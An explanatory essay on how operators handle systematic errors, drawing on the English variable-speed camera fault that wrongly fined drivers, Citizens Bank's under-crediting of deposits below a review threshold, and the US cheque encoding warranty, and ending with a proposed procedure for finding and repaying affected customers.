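National Highways at first thought the problem affected only one place on the M5, Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction* reports. It did not tell the Department for Transport until 10 September 2025, and ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national. Four days later, National Highways told its supplier to stop sending the cameras' variable-speed data to the police, according to the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways NH speeding enforcement issue*.

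That was 265 days after the police warning. If the errors were spread evenly over the whole period, about 400 of the 2,650 occurred while National Highways knew of the report. National Highways later identified wrong activations as far back as 2021, so at least some of the records needed to test the single-site theory must have existed. In February 2025, checking a few other cameras for the same mismatch could have disproved the theory.

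Westall's review, which the government published on 17 November 2026, found ten missed opportunities to respond sooner. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a highly critical blog post, quotes the review's list of eight wider failings, including limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, "voices not heard" and a lack of pace and ownership. The review also concluded that senior leaders should have taken charge more quickly. Westall's findings were critical even though she was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which oversees National Highways.

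Responsibility was also divided between National Highways, which supplied the data, and the police, who decided whether to act on it. The police had to trust the data, and National Highways didn't deal directly with drivers who objected to a fine. An operator in this position needs a rule that any complaint with physical evidence, such as a video, goes straight to someone who can investigate the equipment.

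The public heard about the fault on 16 December 2025, two months after the pause. Ministers said they had waited for an approved solution because an earlier announcement might have changed how people drove. This is a serious concern, since drivers may speed if they know the cameras are off. But people wrongly fined also had to wait, and some may have been paying higher insurance premiums while they did.

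The government said the fault affected cameras on about 0.2% of England's roads. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) quotes a minister's answer that the same 440 miles made up 10% of the strategic road network, the main roads that National Highways runs. Both figures are correct, but the 10% better shows how much of National Highways' own network was affected.

### Repaying drivers and switching off the cameras

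The official guidance *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* told affected drivers that they would be contacted directly and did not need to do anything. The police were to arrange refunds and remove penalty points where relevant. National Highways extended its search back to 2019, when the upgrade that caused the fault began.

Other losses were harder to recover. A driver with points on their licence may pay more for insurance for years, and one who is banned may lose a job. Bennett reports in *Thousands more speeding cases could be axed over faulty cameras* that a minister said drivers might be able to claim such losses if they could prove them. Highways News' *Thames Valley Police comment on National Highways camera issues* adds that National Highways would run the compensation scheme. Asking for proof prevents inflated claims, but a driver may struggle to show what an insurer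 would have charged without the points. National Highways could ask insurers for typical price increases and offer a standard amount, while still allowing drivers to claim more.

The fault also affected cases in which the driver probably had been speeding. Police forces cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, which some drivers take instead of penalty points. The number of cancelled courses was many times the number of known wrong activations. When an operator can't show which of its records are reliable, it may have to drop correct charges along with the wrong ones.

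Repairing the system proved even harder. The Home Office had approved a fix by December 2025, but it was still not in place the following October, as Ames reported. Further testing then revealed a second possible fault from the same upgrade. According to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026), National Highways estimated that the probability of the conditions for this fault occurring was no more than 0.1%, and there was no evidence that it had affected a real case.

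The Home Office still withdrew the cameras' type approval after concluding that nobody could fix the problems in a reasonable time. Type approval makes it easier to use a device's data as evidence in court. National Highways ended its contract to use the cameras for enforcement and arranged extra patrols and checks with other cameras. Auto Express says that the 154 faulty cameras were among 400 of that model and that the rest would keep working. But Ames believes the fault affected every camera of that model on the motorways with variable speed limits.

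Withdrawing approval over a fault that may never have affected anyone is easier to justify when camera records are used in criminal cases. Drivers are poorly placed to challenge a record that a court accepts as fact, and the first fault had shown that such records could be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. If the only harm were a few wrong fines, withdrawal would look excessive. The drawback is that fewer cameras will catch drivers who speed.

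### Small differences at Citizens Bank

National Highways was slow to find its errors, but Citizens Bank's system flagged them as they happened. Customers making a deposit wrote the total on a slip and handed it over with their cheques and cash. The bank's system read the slip, added up the deposited items and flagged any difference between the two totals. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Consent Order* (2015) describes what happened next. Citizens agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

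If the amount read from the deposit slip differed from the total of the cheques and cash by more than $50, staff looked at the documents and corrected the deposit. The bank lowered this threshold to $25 in September 2012. Below the threshold, it credited the amount read from the slip, even when it knew the cheques and cash came to a different total. In most cases where the two differed, the slip reading was wrong.

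Suppose a customer deposited cheques worth $238 and the system read the slip as $208. Before September 2012, the $30 difference was too small for a correction, so the bank credited the customer with $208 and recorded the missing $30 in its own general ledger. If the system had read $268, the customer would have gained $30 at the bank's expense.

From January 2008 to November 2013, Citizens credited customers with about $12.3 million less than they had deposited. Because each uncorrected difference was at most $50, the errors must have affected at least 246,000 deposits, or more than 3,400 a month. Many customers probably never noticed. The receipt showed the amount the customer had written on the slip, so even someone who kept it would have seen the error only by comparing it with a later statement.

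The bank's own policy required a limited review of middle-sized differences, most recently those between $5 and $25, but in most cases staff didn't carry it out. Citizens failed to detect this because its oversight was weak. A monthly audit of 100 differences from that range would have revealed it at once. The bank also told customers in the account agreement that it verified deposits, which the CFPB found deceptive.

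The order required Citizens to set aside at least $11 million for refunds and pay the CFPB a $7.5 million penalty. Two other federal regulators also imposed penalties, bringing total penalties to $20.5 million.

### Who pays for a tolerance

A tolerance is a difference the operator decides is too small to investigate. Having one is reasonable, because checking a two-cent difference costs more than two cents. At Citizens, however, the tolerance saved the bank work while customers bore part of the loss.

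A hypothetical bank finds 10,000 small differences a month, averaging $12. The slip reading is too low in 6,000 cases and too high in 4,000. Reviewing them all at $3 each would cost $30,000. If the bank instead credits every slip as read, it keeps $72,000 that belongs to customers and gives away $48,000, so it gains $24,000 and also saves the $30,000. Its ledger shows only the net gain, but 6,000 customers have lost $72,000 that the overpayments to other customers don't repay.

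If the bank always credited the higher amount when it skipped a review, customers would no longer lose money. The bank would give away the $48,000, which is more than the $30,000 it would spend on reviews. For differences of $2, it would give away only $8,000, so skipping the review would be cheaper. With these numbers, the two options cost the same at a difference of $7.50, because 40% of $7.50 is $3. A bank that bore the cost of its own tolerance would therefore set it well below $25.

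This rule assumes the bank reads the cheques correctly, and a dishonest customer could exploit it by adding $7 to every slip. The bank can prevent this by counting differences for each customer and reviewing everything after, say, the third in a month.

In 2016, the CFPB, the Federal Reserve and three other federal regulators issued joint guidance on this problem. They expect banks and credit unions to avoid or reconcile differences in deposits, or to resolve them in a way that doesn't disadvantage customers. Banks must also describe their practices accurately. The guidance therefore allows a tolerance, but not one that credits customers with less than they deposited.

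### The encoding warranty

When the loss falls on another bank, US law assigns it more directly. Before a cheque goes to the bank that will pay it, someone encodes the amount in a form that machines can read. Under section 4-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, whoever does this guarantees the accuracy of the encoded information to the banks that handle the cheque afterwards. If a business encodes cheques before depositing them, its bank gives the same guarantee.

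Suppose a bank receives a $50,000 cheque and encodes it as $5,000. The paying bank takes $5,000 from the cheque writer's account and sends it on. When somebody notices the error, the paying bank still owes $45,000. It can take this from the writer's account, but if the account now holds only $30,000, the paying bank is $15,000 short. The bank that made the error has to cover that loss, along with expenses and lost interest.

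If the same bank had encoded a $5,000 cheque as $50,000, the paying bank could charge the cheque's writer only $5,000. It could recover the other $45,000 from the bank that made the error.

The rule puts the loss on the bank that usually has the best chance to catch a misreading. A toll road operator could put a similar term in its vendor contract, so that the vendor pays for the consequences of each wrong bill instead of a small penalty for missing an accuracy target. But the warranty protects only the later banks, so a customer who deposited the $50,000 cheque and was credited with only $5,000 has to rely on the account agreement, other law, or the bank noticing the error.

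### A correction procedure

Once an operator confirms an error, it should stop acting on the labels that the fault could affect. This hold can be narrow at first, but the operator should have other equipment tested for the same problem within days. It also has to suspend deadlines, late fees and debt collection for bills it has already sent. It should save the images, logs and software version before anyone changes the system. Otherwise, an operator that normally deletes toll pictures after 90 days may lose the evidence it needs to find the people it charged.

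The next task is to find everyone affected without waiting for complaints. The operator can search its records for the conditions that caused the error, starting from the date of the change that introduced it. For example, a toll road whose cameras misread zeros as 8s on a new plate design could check every bill sent to a plate with an 8 since that design appeared. Checking 60,000 such bills at $0.30 each would cost $18,000. If 1% were wrong, the search would find 600 people to repay. If only half of them would have complained, waiting for complaints would have left 300 without refunds.

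The refund should cover more than the original charge. The Citizens order required the bank to repay overdraft fees, monthly maintenance fees and other charges that customers had incurred because of the missing money, with interest on the total. An operator can usually find these fees in its own records, so it shouldn't ask customers to prove them. It must also correct any records it has passed on, such as a debt reported to a collection agency or a notice that led to a blocked vehicle registration. Undercharging some customers doesn't reduce what the operator owes to others.

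People who have moved or closed their accounts are easy to miss. Citizens had to credit open accounts, send cheques to former customers, and search for a new address if a cheque came back. If it still couldn't find someone, it had to keep the money available for up to 360 days. Its letters had to explain why the customer was being paid and how the bank had calculated the amount. Customers did not have to give up any legal rights to receive the money.

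The order also removed much of Citizens' incentive to overlook people who were owed refunds. If the refunds came to less than the $11 million, after an allowance for differences that had caused no harm, Citizens had to pay the remainder to the CFPB. An outside consultant also had to check a sample of accounts. An operator that corrects an error voluntarily can reduce its own incentive to overlook people by committing a fixed sum, based on an estimate of the total harm, and giving away whatever it can't return.

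The operator then has to fix the cause, which may not be in the recognition software. The English speed cameras had to use the correct speed limit at the correct time, and more training images would not have helped with that. Citizens needed to replace its rule that staff should ignore differences, and it moved to a different deposit system in November 2013. Until the operator has tested the repair, it can have people check the affected transactions or delay sending the charges.

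Finally, the operator has to measure the error rate again. If the speed cameras' error rate was 0.04% before the repair, a random audit would need about 7,500 error-free activations to show that the rate had fallen below that level. Most of these would come from times when the limit hadn't just changed, so they would show little about whether the repair worked. Testers would learn more by changing a sign repeatedly on a closed road, or by checking every activation within a minute of a change. They should also look for other faults from the same upgrade, since that is how the second possible fault in the English cameras was found.
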